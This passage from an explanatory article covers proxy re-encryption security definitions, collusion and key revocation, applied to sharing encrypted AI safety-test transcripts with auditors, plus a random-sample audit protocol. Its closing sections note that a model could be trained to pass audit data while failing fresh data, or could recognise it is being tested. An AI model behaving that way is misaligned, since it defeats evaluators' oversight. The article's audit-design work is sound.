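
The scheme nevertheless has CPA security if the underlying encryption is circular secure, meaning that encryptions of secret keys reveal nothing, even when Alice's key is encrypted to Bob and Bob's to Alice. In the CPA game, the attacker sees the owner's secret key only encrypted under honest users' public keys. With circular security, the attacker cannot distinguish these ciphertexts from encryptions of zeros, which would not help them. Cohen proves that any attacker who beats the trivial scheme can be turned into an attack on circular security with half the advantage. The known circular-secure schemes that rest on standard assumptions need a limit on the number of keys, so his proof allows a fixed number of honest users and any number of corrupted ones.

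The usual CPA game allows conversions between two honest users or between two corrupted users, but never from an honest user to a corrupted one. Otherwise, an attacker could have the challenge ciphertext converted for a corrupted user and read it. But the rule also bans converting every other ciphertext this way, even though auditors are appointed to receive those ciphertexts. Cohen also found a weakness of this type in an existing scheme. Sato and Shikata's *Bounded CCA2-Secure Proxy Re-encryption from Lattices* identifies that scheme as one of the practical ones based on lattices, a family of mathematical problems that designers use to defend against quantum computers.

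Cohen's remedy is *HRA security*, for "honest re-encryption attack". The attacker can choose messages and have them encrypted to the owner, then converted for a corrupted user, both before and after it sees the challenge ciphertext. The challenger refuses only to convert the challenge ciphertext for a corrupted user, whether directly or through an honest one. The ciphertexts must be honest, meaning the scheme's own encryption procedure produced them. For the developer, HRA security means that receiving 500 data keys through the proxy does not help an auditor decrypt the other 9,500.

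A scheme with CPA security also has HRA security if it has a property that Cohen calls *re-encryption simulation*. This property requires that a recipient with the original ciphertext, the message and its own secret key can produce the converted ciphertext, or one that looks the same, without the owner's secret key. The recipient could then have made the conversions itself, so adding them to the game does not help an attacker. The trivial scheme lacks this property because nobody can produce an encryption of the owner's secret key without knowing the key or being given that encryption.

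A short calculation shows that the 2005 scheme has the property. In the earlier example, the original ciphertext was (g², 16), the message was 6 and the auditor's b₂ was 5. Modulo 23, dividing 16 by 6 gives the mask, 18, and raising 18 to the fifth power gives 3. The auditor therefore gets (3, 16), the same ciphertext the proxy sent. Cohen proves HRA security for two existing schemes. He suspects that many schemes based on bilinear maps, perhaps all, would allow re-encryption to be simulated if the proxy added fresh randomness to each conversion. He also notes that many schemes designed only for CPA security reach HRA security with minimal changes, which suggests that the problem lay more often in the definition than in the schemes.

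Derler and co-authors independently noticed the same gap and proposed a different definition, *RIND-CPA security*. Their attacker can have the proxy re-encrypt anything, including strings that no honest sender would produce, but only before seeing the challenge ciphertext. Cohen proves that neither definition implies the other. For example, an HRA-secure scheme remains HRA-secure if it is altered so that the proxy reveals its re-encryption key whenever it receives one special symbol, because honest encryption never produces that symbol. A RIND-CPA attacker, however, can submit the symbol and win.

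The opposite example uses two layers of encryption and a contrived proxy that converts both at once. The attacker encrypts the challenge ciphertext as if it were a message, has the result converted for a corrupted user, and decrypts both layers. The HRA rules allow this conversion because the outer ciphertext was honestly generated, but the RIND-CPA rules forbid it because the request comes after the challenge.

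Cohen considers HRA security the better replacement for CPA security, and his reasoning applies to audits. Auditors receive converted data keys both before and after the developer encrypts any given transcript, but RIND-CPA security covers only the conversions that come before. The RIND-CPA definition also includes only one honest and one corrupted user, although Cohen says this would be easy to change. Protection against malformed ciphertexts is still valuable if auditors can send the proxy anything they like, but less so if the proxy converts only the wrapped keys on the developer's published list.

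### Ciphertexts that an attacker has altered

Such a list would be useful for the 2005 scheme, since anyone can alter its ciphertexts in a predictable way. Doubling the second part of (g², 16) gives (g², 9), which decrypts to 12, twice the original message. An attacker who could get the altered ciphertext decrypted would only have to divide by 2 to recover the message. *CCA security*, for "chosen-ciphertext attack", is secrecy against attackers who can also submit ciphertexts of their own making for decryption or re-encryption.

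An attacker might get such help by accident. *A Parametric Family of Attack Models for Proxy Re-Encryption* (Nuñez, Agudo and Lopez, 2015) repeats an example in which a mail server forwards Alice's encrypted email to Bob. An attacker sends Alice a ciphertext, and she replies, "Did you send the following attachment to me?", with the decrypted contents attached. If Bob replies instead and attaches what the server sent him, the attacker obtains a re-encryption. An auditor who reported a corrupted transcript and attached the file could make the same mistake.

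For ordinary public-key encryption, CCA security means that nobody can turn a ciphertext into a different one with a related message, but proxy re-encryption does this by design. If the rules of the security game only barred the attacker from requesting decryption of the challenge ciphertext, the attacker could have it re-encrypted for another user, request decryption of the result, and win against every scheme.

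Canetti and Hohenberger resolved the conflict in 2007 by extending the ban to the *derivatives* of the challenge ciphertext. These include the ciphertext itself and anything the attacker obtains by having a derivative converted. If the attacker has asked for the re-encryption key from the owner to another user, they also include every ciphertext for that user that decrypts to one of the two challenge messages. The attacker may not have a derivative decrypted or converted for a corrupted user, but may submit anything else. A secure scheme can thus allow the authorised conversion while resisting every other useful change. They also built a scheme that meets this definition.

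Papers do not always mean the same thing by "CCA-secure". In *CCA1* the attacker can make requests only before receiving the challenge ciphertext, and in *CCA2* it can also make them afterwards. Nuñez and colleagues apply this distinction separately to decryption and re-encryption. A game can allow each kind of request never, only before the challenge, or throughout, which gives nine possible games. They regard a game as meaningful only if both kinds have the same limit. An attacker can usually get a re-encryption more easily than a decryption, because the proxy is an online service and decryption needs somebody's secret key. A game that allows decryption requests but no re-encryption requests therefore omits the likelier attack.

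### A claimed level that failed

Elena Kirshanova's 2014 lattice-based scheme was supposed to be CCA1-secure, but its proof assumed an attacker who could obtain decryptions but had no meaningful access to re-encryption. Nuñez and colleagues found that an attacker who could send the proxy enough re-encryption requests could recover the re-encryption key.

In this scheme, the proxy changes one part of the ciphertext, a row of numbers, by multiplying it by a matrix that serves as the re-encryption key. Suppose the matrix has the rows (5, 2) and (7, 4). An attacker who submits the row (1, 0) gets back (5, 2), and one who submits (0, 1) gets back (7, 4). The real matrix is far larger, but an attacker can recover all of it with one request for each unknown row. The attacker can then convert the challenge ciphertext for a corrupted user and read it without further help from the proxy.

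A proxy might reject such suspicious rows, so Nuñez and colleagues give a version of the attack that uses ordinary encryptions of random messages. The attacker stacks these ciphertexts into a matrix P and the proxy's answers into a matrix P′. Because P′ = P·rk, the attacker can compute rk = P⁻¹·P′. Every ciphertext in this version is honestly generated, so the attack would also break HRA security, which Cohen defined two years later. An auditor who had received enough converted data keys could compute the re-encryption key and then decrypt the remaining transcripts without the proxy.

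Nuñez and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise after the multiplication. They also note that designers usually make ciphertexts publicly verifiable, so that the proxy can reject malformed ones without reading them, though this check alone would not stop the version of the attack that uses honest ciphertexts. Kirshanova's proof may well be correct for the game that it used, so a buyer has to check the rules of the game as well as the scheme's security label. In a revised version of their paper, Nuñez and colleagues withdrew one of their own theorems about how the nine games relate, because they had found a flaw in its proof and no simple way to fix it, but the attack does not depend on that theorem.

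### Quantum computers and archives kept for years

Both assumptions behind the 2005 scheme would fail against a large, reliable quantum computer. Such a machine could use Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm to compute discrete logarithms quickly, so it could recover a₁ from the developer's public value Z^a₁ and unwrap every data key in the archive. No publicly known machine is powerful enough to do this at realistic key lengths.

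Evaluation records may have to stay secret for a long time. A transcript with workable instructions for making a pathogen could be as dangerous in 20 years as it is today. Someone who copies the encrypted archive now can keep it until a quantum computer can break the public-key encryption that wraps the data keys, and the developer cannot protect that copy by changing its keys later. Known quantum attacks are much less effective against good symmetric ciphers, and a 256-bit data key leaves a wide margin against them. But each wrapped data key is stored beside the file it opens, so an attacker who breaks the wrapping can decrypt the file.

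The main alternative is lattice-based schemes, many of which rely on the difficulty of a problem called *learning with errors*. Given enough exact equations such as 3s₁ + 5s₂ = 7 modulo 23, anyone can find the secret numbers s₁ and s₂ with school algebra. If each equation is off by a small, unknown amount, the errors grow as the solver combines equations. With hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to find the secrets, even with a quantum computer.

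Switching to lattice-based schemes currently means accepting a weaker guarantee. In 2025, Sato and Shikata knew of lattice-based schemes with CPA, CCA1 or HRA security, but of no quantum-resistant scheme with full CCA2 security. Wang, Zhao and Wang (2021) announced a detailed HRA-secure construction in *PREs with HRA Security and Key Privacy Based on Standard LWE Assumptions*, but the paper was withdrawn in May 2023.

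Sato and Shikata propose a compromise they call *bounded CCA2 security*. The attacker can submit altered ciphertexts before and after the challenge, but can request at most t_d decryptions and t_r re-encryptions, limits the designer fixes in advance. Their scheme builds on Kyber, an encryption method the US National Institute of Standards and Technology selected for protection against quantum computers.

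Each user in the basic version of the construction has u key pairs. For each message, the sender creates a one-time signing key, and the matching verification key determines which of the recipient's u public keys to encrypt with. The sender then signs the result. An attacker who alters the ciphertext must sign it again with a new signing key, which changes the set of public keys selected. These sets overlap so little that a limited number of requests cannot expose all the keys that protect the challenge ciphertext. The proxy converts a ciphertext to the auditor's keys and signs it with a new signing key. A more compact version adds the selected public keys together, so the sender needs only one ciphertext under the combined key.

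The limits matter for a large audit, where three auditors could make 30,000 requests. A cautious developer would set t_r at least that high or change its keys before reaching the limit. Higher limits require more key pairs, and a re-encryption key in the basic version has u² parts, so it could become inconveniently large.

### What an owner can rely on

The table shows what each level guarantees a developer about transcripts the proxy has not converted. These guarantees apply when the auditor does not have the re-encryption key and does not combine its secrets with the proxy's.

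| Level | What the developer can rely on | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CPA | The proxy and outsiders cannot read the transcripts | A single converted data key might give the auditor the developer's secret key |
| HRA | An auditor who has received many honestly made data keys still cannot open the others | The auditor might learn more by having altered ciphertexts converted |
| RIND-CPA | Altered ciphertexts that the auditor had converted before the developer encrypted a transcript do not help to open it | Later conversions might help |
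| Bounded CCA2 | Altered ciphertexts do not help, up to a fixed number of requests | The guarantee ends at the limit |
| CCA2 | Altered ciphertexts do not help, however many the auditor submits | No known lattice-based scheme had reached this level by 2025 |

Sato and Shikata write that the relation between CCA2 and HRA security is unknown, so the rows cannot be read as a ranking from weakest to strongest. A developer should ask for a proof of the property it needs.

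Many of these games also assume that the challenger generates everyone's keys properly, but real auditors generate their own. They assume too that the attacker chooses which users to corrupt at the start, whereas hackers may break into an honest auditor's computer halfway through an audit. Some newer definitions allow for corruption at any time. None of them helps if someone steals the developer's secret key, which decrypts every transcript under any of these schemes.

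A scheme with a sound proof can still be insecure if its code is faulty. In the 2005 scheme, if a broken random number generator produces the same k for two data keys, both keys are encrypted with the same mask. An auditor authorised to read one of the transcripts can divide its encrypted data key by the data key itself to find the mask, then use the mask to decrypt the other transcript. A proof of secrecy also does not show that the transcripts are genuine, since the scheme would protect invented ones equally well.

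## Collusion, misuse by the proxy, and revocation

The guarantees in the security proofs no longer hold if the proxy and an auditor combine what they know. Cryptographers call this *collusion*, but the two don't have to cooperate. A dishonest auditor who steals the re-encryption key from an honest proxy has the same information, as does an intruder who breaks into both computers.

### What the proxy and an auditor can compute together

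In the 1998 scheme, the proxy and auditor can collude to recover the owner's secret key. In the small example, the proxy holds the re-encryption key b/a = 9, and the auditor holds b = 5. Dividing b by b/a gives a, the owner's secret key. Since 1/9 is 5 modulo 11, the result is 5 × 5 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. They can then decrypt everything that anyone has encrypted to the owner.

The throwaway key pair that Egorov and colleagues added doesn't prevent this. The auditor learns the throwaway secret, 7, and the proxy holds 7/3 ≡ 6 (mod 11). Together they can compute 7/6 ≡ 7 × 2 = 14 ≡ 3 (mod 11), which is the original secret key. In the 2003 scheme by Dodis and Ivan, the colluders only have to add their two shares to recover the key.

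Colluders learn less in the 2005 scheme. Its re-encryption key is g^(a₁b₂), or g⁴ in the small example. The auditor removes its own secret by raising the key to the power 1/b₂ = 9, which gives g³⁶ = g³. The colluders then have g^a₁, which Ateniese and colleagues call a "weak" secret, but at realistic sizes they cannot compute a₁ from it.

Colluders who hold the weak secret, g^a₁, can decrypt every convertible ciphertext. Given (g^k, m·Z^(a₁k)), they compute the mask, e(g^k, g^a₁) = Z^(a₁k), and divide it out to recover m. For the ciphertext (g², 16), the mask is e(g², g³) = Z⁶ = 18, and dividing 16 by 18 modulo 23 gives the message, 6.

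The key that a colluding proxy and auditor can recover does not open an owner-only ciphertext, because the bilinear map does not accept the ciphertext's first part. Ateniese and colleagues state this protection but do not fully prove it, since neither half of their theorem covers message secrecy after the owner delegates to a dishonest auditor. Libert and Vergnaud, in *Tracing Malicious Proxies in Proxy Re-Encryption*, set a stricter test for owner-only ciphertexts that gives the attacker every re-encryption key, and prove that their scheme passes it.

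Suppose the developer has approved an auditor for 300 of its 10,000 transcripts. If that auditor colludes with the proxy, the two can read all 10,000, as well as any the developer later adds in convertible form under the same public key.

The proxy could also give the auditor this access without sharing any secrets, by converting the other 9,700 data keys against the developer's instructions. The weak secret is worse for the developer because it still works after the proxy shuts down.

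An honest proxy can still be tricked if it doesn't check the wrapped keys it converts. The auditor takes the first part of a forbidden wrapped key, say g², raises it to a power of its choice, say 3, and submits g⁶ as if it came from another file. The proxy returns e(g⁶, g⁴) = Z²⁴, which is Z². The auditor raises this to the power 1/3 = 4 and gets Z⁸, which is what the proxy would have returned for the forbidden file. The proxy can prevent this by converting only wrapped keys that exactly match the stored ones for approved transcripts.

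### Passing reading rights to others

A scheme is *transitive* if the proxy alone can combine two delegations into a third that nobody approved. The proxy can do this in the 1998 scheme by multiplying b/a by c/b to get c/a. The 2005 scheme prevents it. If the auditor has delegated to a subcontractor whose secret is c₂, the proxy holds g^(a₁b₂) and g^(b₁c₂), but it cannot combine them into g^(a₁c₂) because the auditor's two secrets, b₂ and b₁, do not cancel.

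A scheme is *transferable* if the proxy and an auditor can together pass the auditor's reading rights to someone else. In the 2005 scheme, they need only send that person g^a₁. Ateniese and colleagues knew of no scheme that prevented such transfers and called preventing them the main open problem in the field. Their example is a hospital that lets a pharmacy read patients' files and needs assurance that a drug company won't get access too.

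No encryption can stop the pharmacy from decrypting the files and forwarding copies. The narrower goal is to prevent a recipient from giving someone else lasting access without exposing its own secret key. An auditor would hesitate to expose its key if the same key protected files from other developers. Leaking the weak secret, a single short value, carries no such risk because it does not reveal b₂. The weak secret is also the same whichever auditor took part, so the developer cannot tell who leaked it.

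Ateniese and colleagues thought the weakness was tolerable because the owner already trusts the recipient enough to delegate to it. That argument is less convincing in an audit, where the developer may trust the auditor with 300 transcripts but not with the rest.

Ten years after the first scheme, Libert and Vergnaud still knew of none that prevented transfer. They did not find this surprising, because a proxy and an auditor can always decrypt by combining their secrets, so they must be able to compute something that lets a third party decrypt too. Prevention may still be possible, since a scheme would meet the goal if whatever they computed always exposed the auditor's secret key. But Libert and Vergnaud concluded that deterring transfer was much easier than preventing it.

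### Tracing a leaked key

Their *traceable* scheme puts a serial number in every re-encryption key. Let w be a serial number of seven bits, such as 0110101. The developer has secret values V₀, V₁, …, V₇, and F(w) is V₀ multiplied by the values for the positions where w has a 1. The auditor's public value is Y = h^y, where h is a fixed group element and y is the auditor's secret. The developer has a secret z, picks a random r, and gives the proxy three things:

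- the serial number w
- A = Y^z · F(w)^r
- B = h^r

A convertible ciphertext contains an extra element for V₀ and for each bit position. The proxy combines the elements that match w and uses them with B to cancel F(w)^r. With a different serial number, the terms would not cancel and the conversion would fail. Libert and Vergnaud prove that anyone who could make a working key with an unissued serial number could solve a problem that experts believe is hard.

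A colluding auditor can still raise A and B to the power 1/y to obtain a key that decrypts all the convertible ciphertexts, but that key works only with w. A developer who finds the key can confirm that it is genuine with a short calculation and identify the auditor from the serial number. The developer can blame both the auditor and the proxy, because making the key requires the auditor's secret and the proxy's re-encryption key.

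The evidence against the auditor is weaker if the developer finds a re-encryption key for an unknown public key. A corrupt proxy, perhaps trying to frame the auditor, can produce a valid key for the public value Y^t by itself by raising A and B to some power t. The serial number is then evidence against only the proxy. However, Libert and Vergnaud argue that the original auditor must have helped if the holder of the unknown public key has proved knowledge of the matching secret.

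Tracing makes the ciphertexts longer. With seven-bit serial numbers, enough for 100 auditors, a wrapped data key has ten group elements instead of two. The method requires the developer to be able to inspect the leaked key. If the colluders hide the key inside a program, the developer has to identify it by feeding the program damaged ciphertexts and seeing which ones the program still converts. Libert and Vergnaud estimate that resisting about ten colluding proxies among 100 delegations would then take about 13 kilobytes per ciphertext, or about 130 megabytes for 10,000 wrapped keys. They call this version impractical, and it identifies only proxies, not auditors.

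Tracing deters an auditor from selling or publishing a key, but it does little to deter an auditor from secretly reading the other 9,700 transcripts, because the developer would never find a leaked key to examine.

### Keys that work on a single file

*Advancements in Proxy Re-Encryption* (Lee, 2020) treats any conversion that the owner did not start as unauthorised. The corresponding security property is *token robustness*, where "token" is Lee's word for a re-encryption key. The attacker sees many legitimate tokens and tries to make one that converts an honestly generated ciphertext for a user whose key has never protected that message. Lee proves that a scheme lacks token robustness if its tokens work on more than one file, because the attacker can request a token for one file and apply it to another. The 2005 scheme therefore lacks this property even if no auditor colludes.

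A token also has to depend mathematically on its file. If it only contained a copy of part of the ciphertext, which the proxy checked against the file, a dishonest proxy could replace that copy with one from another file.

Lee's own scheme is a variant of ElGamal. In the notation of the 1998 scheme, the wrapped data key is (g^k, m·g^(ak)). To authorise one conversion, the developer picks a new random number k′ and computes the token (g^k′, g^(bk′ − ak)) from the file's g^k and the auditor's g^b. The proxy replaces the first part of the ciphertext with g^k′ and multiplies the second part by g^(bk′ − ak). The result, (g^k′, m·g^(bk′)), is an ordinary ciphertext for the auditor.

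An auditor who colludes with the proxy here can compute g^(bk′) and use the token to find g^(ak), but this is only the mask of the file the auditor was already allowed to read. An auditor approved for 300 transcripts would not gain access to the other 9,700 this way. Lee's proofs do not cover this case because the thesis assumes that revoked users do not collude directly with the server. In a 2019 revision of the 2017 paper that introduced these ideas, Lee repaired the security game for one-way conversion and removed some incorrect proofs.

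This protection requires the developer to use its secret key for every file that an auditor requests. With about as much work, the developer could unwrap the data key and wrap it for the auditor without a proxy. A developer that wants to keep its secret key offline has to accept re-encryption keys that open more than one file, and can only try to limit how many files each key opens.

### Limiting the damage from collusion

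One way to limit what colluders can decrypt is to create a new key pair for each audit, since the weak secret for one pair can't decrypt anything encrypted under another. This suits an audit whose scope is known in advance, such as all the tests of one model, but not a random sample. If the developer divides the 10,000 transcripts into 100 batches of 100, each with its own key pair, a random sample of 300 will include transcripts from about 95 batches on average. Colluders could then decrypt nearly the whole archive. The developer could instead wait until the sample is drawn and wrap those 300 data keys under a new public key, but it could just as easily wrap them directly for the auditor, without re-encryption.

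*Conditional proxy re-encryption* limits a re-encryption key to files with certain labels. In its 2022 report *Cryptographic Access Protection*, Austria's Secure Information Technology Center (A-SIT) prefers a version in which the sender attaches labels when encrypting and the owner later builds a policy, such as "cybersecurity tests from March", into the re-encryption key. The proxy cannot convert a file whose labels don't satisfy the policy. A-SIT's security game gives the attacker the auditor's secret key as well as re-encryption keys whose policies don't match the target file, so the definition covers collusion between the proxy and the auditor. The report only sketches the proof, which relies on the security of the component schemes.

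With conditional keys, the developer has to trust whoever labels the files, since a mislabeled customer file could become readable. Random samples are again awkward. The developer could label each transcript with its number and, after the draw, make a single key whose policy lists the 300 sampled numbers. The developer would then need its offline secret key only once, but the policy would be unusually long.

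Ateniese and colleagues also designed a *time-limited* scheme. A trusted server broadcasts a new random group element hᵢ for each period i, such as a month, and senders use it when they encrypt. The auditor chooses a secret bᵢ for that period and publishes hᵢ^bᵢ. The developer uses this to make a re-encryption key that works only on that period's files. If the auditor and the proxy collude, they can open all the convertible files from that period but none from other periods.

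The period is when the sender encrypted the file, not when the auditor reads it, so a re-encryption key for March still opens March's transcripts years later. The scheme also depends on the server choosing its values honestly. If the server secretly set April's value to March's raised to a known power s, it could give s to colluders, who could then open April's files by raising their March secret to the same power. An expiry date on an ordinary re-encryption key, as in the ZeroDB design, works only if the proxy enforces it.

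The developer can also split the re-encryption key among several proxies. Ateniese and colleagues describe a protocol by Markus Jakobsson in which each proxy holds a share, and the owner's keys stay safe as long as some of the proxies are honest. In a simple split of the 2005 key, the developer divides g⁴ into g², g⁵ and g⁸, whose product is g¹⁵ = g⁴. For the ciphertext (g², 16), the three proxies apply the bilinear map to g² and their shares and return 16, 12 and 9. The auditor multiplies these modulo 23 and gets 3, the value a single proxy would have sent.

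An auditor who colludes with two of the three proxies still lacks the third share, and a single honest proxy can block an unapproved request. But one broken proxy also stops the audit. A design that needs only two of the three proxies would tolerate one failure, though two dishonest proxies could then bypass the third. Either way, the developer has to trust that the proxies are independent, because three proxies run by the same company, or vulnerable to the same attacker, give little more protection than one.

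### Ending an auditor's access

To revoke an auditor's access, the developer tells the proxy to stop using the re-encryption key and delete it. A-SIT contrasts this with attribute-based encryption, in which recipients hold keys that open any file matching their attributes. Revoking access in that system means issuing new keys to the remaining users and reprocessing the affected files. With proxy re-encryption, a former auditor who steals more wrapped keys can't open them, because the proxy hasn't converted them.

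Deleting the re-encryption key revokes access only if no copy survives. The proxy's operator may have backups, and nobody can prove that the operator has deleted every copy. If the auditor has already colluded with the proxy, the weak secret remains usable after the key is deleted.

The auditor may also have kept the data keys of files it has read, which Lee calls *key scraping*. Re-encryption changes only the wrapped key, so someone with the data key can still decrypt the file no matter how many times the proxy converts the wrapped key. A user with limited storage might not keep every file but could easily keep the keys. At 128 bits each, 300 data keys take up 4,800 bytes, and all 10,000 take up 160,000 bytes.

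The developer's options depend on what the former auditor still has:

| What the former auditor has | What the developer can do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own secret key | Have the proxy delete the re-encryption key | The proxy keeps a copy |
| The re-encryption key or the weak secret | Create a new key pair and wrap every data key again | The storage host or the auditor keeps the old wrapped keys |
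| Data keys | Encrypt those files again with new data keys | Someone keeps the old encrypted files |
| Readable transcripts | Nothing technical | The auditor keeps or shares them |

Encrypting the files again does not invalidate the developer's commitment if that commitment fixes the unencrypted transcripts.

A developer might ask the server to re-encrypt the archive under a new key to avoid downloading everything. Nobody can stop a dishonest server from keeping old data and using them to undo the change, so Lee measures how much the server would have to keep. In some schemes, data no larger than the re-encryption key are enough. In Lee's own scheme, the server has to keep as much data as the original ciphertext, but even that takes little storage when the ciphertext is only a wrapped data key.

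### Contracts, logs and separate operators

Once an auditor has read a transcript, the developer has to rely on a contract that forbids copying and sets a date for deletion. The proxy's operator needs contractual duties too, such as deleting revoked keys and reporting break-ins. A provider's assurances may be unreliable, however. Lee gives the example of the file-storage company Dropbox, which stated in April 2011 that its employees were not able to access users' files. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian pointed out that this conflicted with Dropbox's claim that it could detect when a customer uploaded a file it already had. Within two weeks the company had changed its wording to say that employees were "prohibited" from viewing the files. A developer should check whether a proxy's operator is promising that its employees are unable to access the data or only that they are forbidden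 to.

Access logs can help detect misuse. The proxy can record each conversion, but a colluding proxy can leave entries out, and an auditor who uses the weak secret doesn't need the proxy. The storage host should therefore keep its own download log. If an auditor has downloaded 10,000 encrypted files and the proxy has recorded only 300 conversions, the developer has reason to investigate. This check fails if the host gives the files to anonymous users, as in the Chefs design. The developer should see the logs only after the audit, since they reveal which transcripts the auditor chose.

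The developer may also need a record of its own staff's decisions. If several employees share its secret key, a valid re-encryption key does not show which of them authorised the access. Lee proposes *ciphertext origin authentication*, which lets the recipient verify who started the latest re-encryption. An ordinary signature on the transcript would identify only its original signer.

The auditor should not run the proxy, because it would then hold everything it needs to compute the weak secret. If the developer runs the proxy, collusion with the auditor is no longer a concern, but the developer can see the requests and delay or refuse them. An independent operator avoids both problems as long as neither side controls it. The developer could also split the re-encryption key with that operator and keep one share. No auditor could then read extra transcripts without the developer's help, but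 the developer could again stop the audit by refusing to respond.

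## Checking a safety attestation with re-encrypted data

Proxy re-encryption lets the auditor read what the developer encrypted, but neither it nor the developer's signature on the attestation proves that those records are true. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes, in discussing signed records for AI audits, that a signature proves only that a trusted key signed a statement.

An audit "without exposing the data" can also mean two things. The auditor may read some of the records while they stay hidden from the proxy and the public, or the records may stay hidden from the auditor too, who learns only a result such as the number of successes. Proxy re-encryption on its own allows only the first kind of audit, because the second requires computing the result while the data stay encrypted.

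### What the developer asserts

A developer that attests to a success rate of at most 2% on the dangerous task claims that at most 200 of the 10,000 transcripts are labeled "success", that each label fits its transcript, that there were no other attempts, and that the transcripts came from the model it names. Readers will also assume that the test measures the danger well.

Even a true success rate of 2% may be less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

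### A design for auditing a random sample

The protocol below combines known parts in a way that nobody appears to have published or tested. Its sampling steps come from *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026). That paper's protocol, NoCherry, is meant for private AI benchmarks and similar collections, and does not use re-encryption. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking how a company trained a model, also draws its audit sample only after the company has committed to its evidence.

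The developer commits to the transcripts with a *hash tree*. To build it, the developer hashes each transcript together with its label and a secret random value, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until only one hash, the *root*, is left. For 10,000 transcripts, the pairing takes 14 rounds, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Publishing the 32-byte root commits the developer to the whole archive. To check one transcript against the root, the auditor needs that transcript's random value and up to 14 other hashes.

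1. **Commitment.** The developer encrypts each transcript with its label and random value, and wraps the data keys in convertible form. It signs an attestation that contains the claimed rate, the root, the grading rules and a commitment to the list of labels. The auditor receives the list of labels without the transcripts and counts the successes.
2. **Registration.** The developer sends the attestation to several independent servers, which sign a receipt with the time of arrival.
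3. **Draw.** A *randomness beacon*, a network whose members jointly publish an unpredictable number at fixed intervals, produces a new value. A fixed formula combines this value with the commitment and selects 300 transcripts.
4. **Conversion.** The proxy, which already holds the re-encryption key, works out the same 300 numbers and converts only those data keys.
5. **Regrading.** The auditor decrypts the 300 transcripts, checks each one against the root, grades it afresh and compares the result with the developer's label. A transcript that is missing or won't open counts against the developer.
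6. **Verdict.** The auditor signs a statement that names the root, the beacon value and the number of wrong labels.

NoCherry uses a beacon that publishes a value every three seconds. The developer names the current round in its commitment, and the value published two rounds later determines the selection. Servers must reject commitments that arrive too late, so that the developer cannot see the selection and then adjust its records. The auditor cannot influence the selection either, which protects the developer from an auditor that wants particular transcripts for reasons other than the audit.

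In NoCherry, the data holder reveals the selected items itself. An independent proxy removes the need for this, but the benefit is modest because a data holder's refusal to reveal the items would count as a failed audit anyway.

A dishonest developer could also register many versions of the same archive, using different random values to get a new draw each time, and show the auditor only the version whose sample looked best. If the chance of being caught on a single draw is P, the developer escapes on at least one of g draws with probability 1 − P^g. With P = 95%, five draws raise the chance of escape from 5% to about 23%.

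Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the auditor fix a name for the audit and a list of required servers in advance. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, and after the draw the auditor checks directly with the servers what they registered. This works if at least one server is honest. However, a real server failure also causes the audit to fail, because the auditor can't distinguish it from an abandoned draw. In one set of tests, only 39 of 70 trials completed at all three servers, so such failures could be common unless the design allows more time.

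### How much 300 transcripts can show

Suppose that the true rate is 3%. There are then 300 successes, but the developer has labelled only 200 of them correctly and has marked the other 100 as failures. If k of n transcripts have false labels and the auditor draws m, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With n = 10,000, k = 100 and m = 300, P is about 95%. The auditor reads 3% of the archive.

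| False labels | True rate | Chance that 300 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4% | 99.8% | About 150 |
| 100 | 3% | 95% | About 300 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 78% | About 580 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 26% | About 2,600 |

If the auditor finds no false label, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3%. To confirm the 2% claim exactly, it would have to read nearly everything, because a single false label could put the rate over the limit.

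The labels make the sample much more informative, because one clear contradiction is enough to show an error. Without them, an auditor could only count the successes among its 300 transcripts, and would expect six at a true rate of 2% and nine at 3%. An archive with a true rate of 3% would yield six or fewer about a fifth of the time, so the auditor could not reliably distinguish the two rates from the count.

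All these figures assume that the auditor regrades reliably. If the auditor recognises only 80% of the false labels it reads, the 95% chance of finding one falls to 91%. Wrongly disputing correct labels is a bigger problem. At an error rate of just 1%, the auditor would dispute at least one correct label in about 95% of audits of honest developers. The auditor could allow up to five disagreements, but then a developer with 100 false labels would pass about 45% of the time. Attempts at dangerous tasks often end in partial success, and graders may well disagree on more than 1% of these cases. The parties therefore need precise grading rules and a third grader for disputed cases, and they should agree on both before the draw.

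### What the sample cannot show

Suppose the developer made 10,400 attempts, of which 600 succeeded, and left 400 of the successes out of the archive before committing to it. The true success rate is 5.8%, but the rate in the archive is 2%. Every label in the archive is correct, so the audit passes no matter how many transcripts the auditor reads. Karamuk and colleagues state this limit and note that election auditors separately check whether the set of ballots is complete.

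An append-only log is a partial remedy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends one, built on a hash tree, that exposes any later deletion or change. For a safety test, the evaluation server should log each attempt when it starts, before anyone knows the result. The log can't reveal attempts on a machine that never reports to it. An auditor would need computing records or conversations with staff to find those, and an evaluator working inside the company can get these more easily.

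The transcripts might also come from a different model than the one the public uses. The developer can put a hash of the model's parameters in the attestation, but this alone does not show that the hashed model wrote the transcripts. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes a stronger link, in which the company commits to a model during the audit and later uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the same model produced each answer. An auditor could instead rerun some of the sampled tests on the public model. That comparison is difficult if the developer tested a helpful-only version, since the public model may refuse the task. The developer should therefore state in the attestation which version it tested and which safeguards were active.

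Even the right model may behave differently under test than in ordinary use. Luck and colleagues show that a company that knows the audit data in advance can train a model to do well on them and badly on fresh data of the same kind. Cryptographic proof that the model hasn't changed does not prevent this. The remedy is to choose the test questions after the developer has committed to the model. But a model may also recognise from the form of a task that it is being tested, and no cryptographic method detects that. Evaluators have to look for signs of it in the test transcripts or compare the transcripts with records of ordinary use.

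Finally, the test may be poor. A broken tool or too little time could keep a capable model below 2%, and the protocol would still confirm the number. Only people who understand the task can judge whether the test is adequate. Reading whole transcripts helps the auditor do this, because 300 of them may well reveal a tool that keeps failing, which the total alone would not show.

### Sharing the work between developer and auditors

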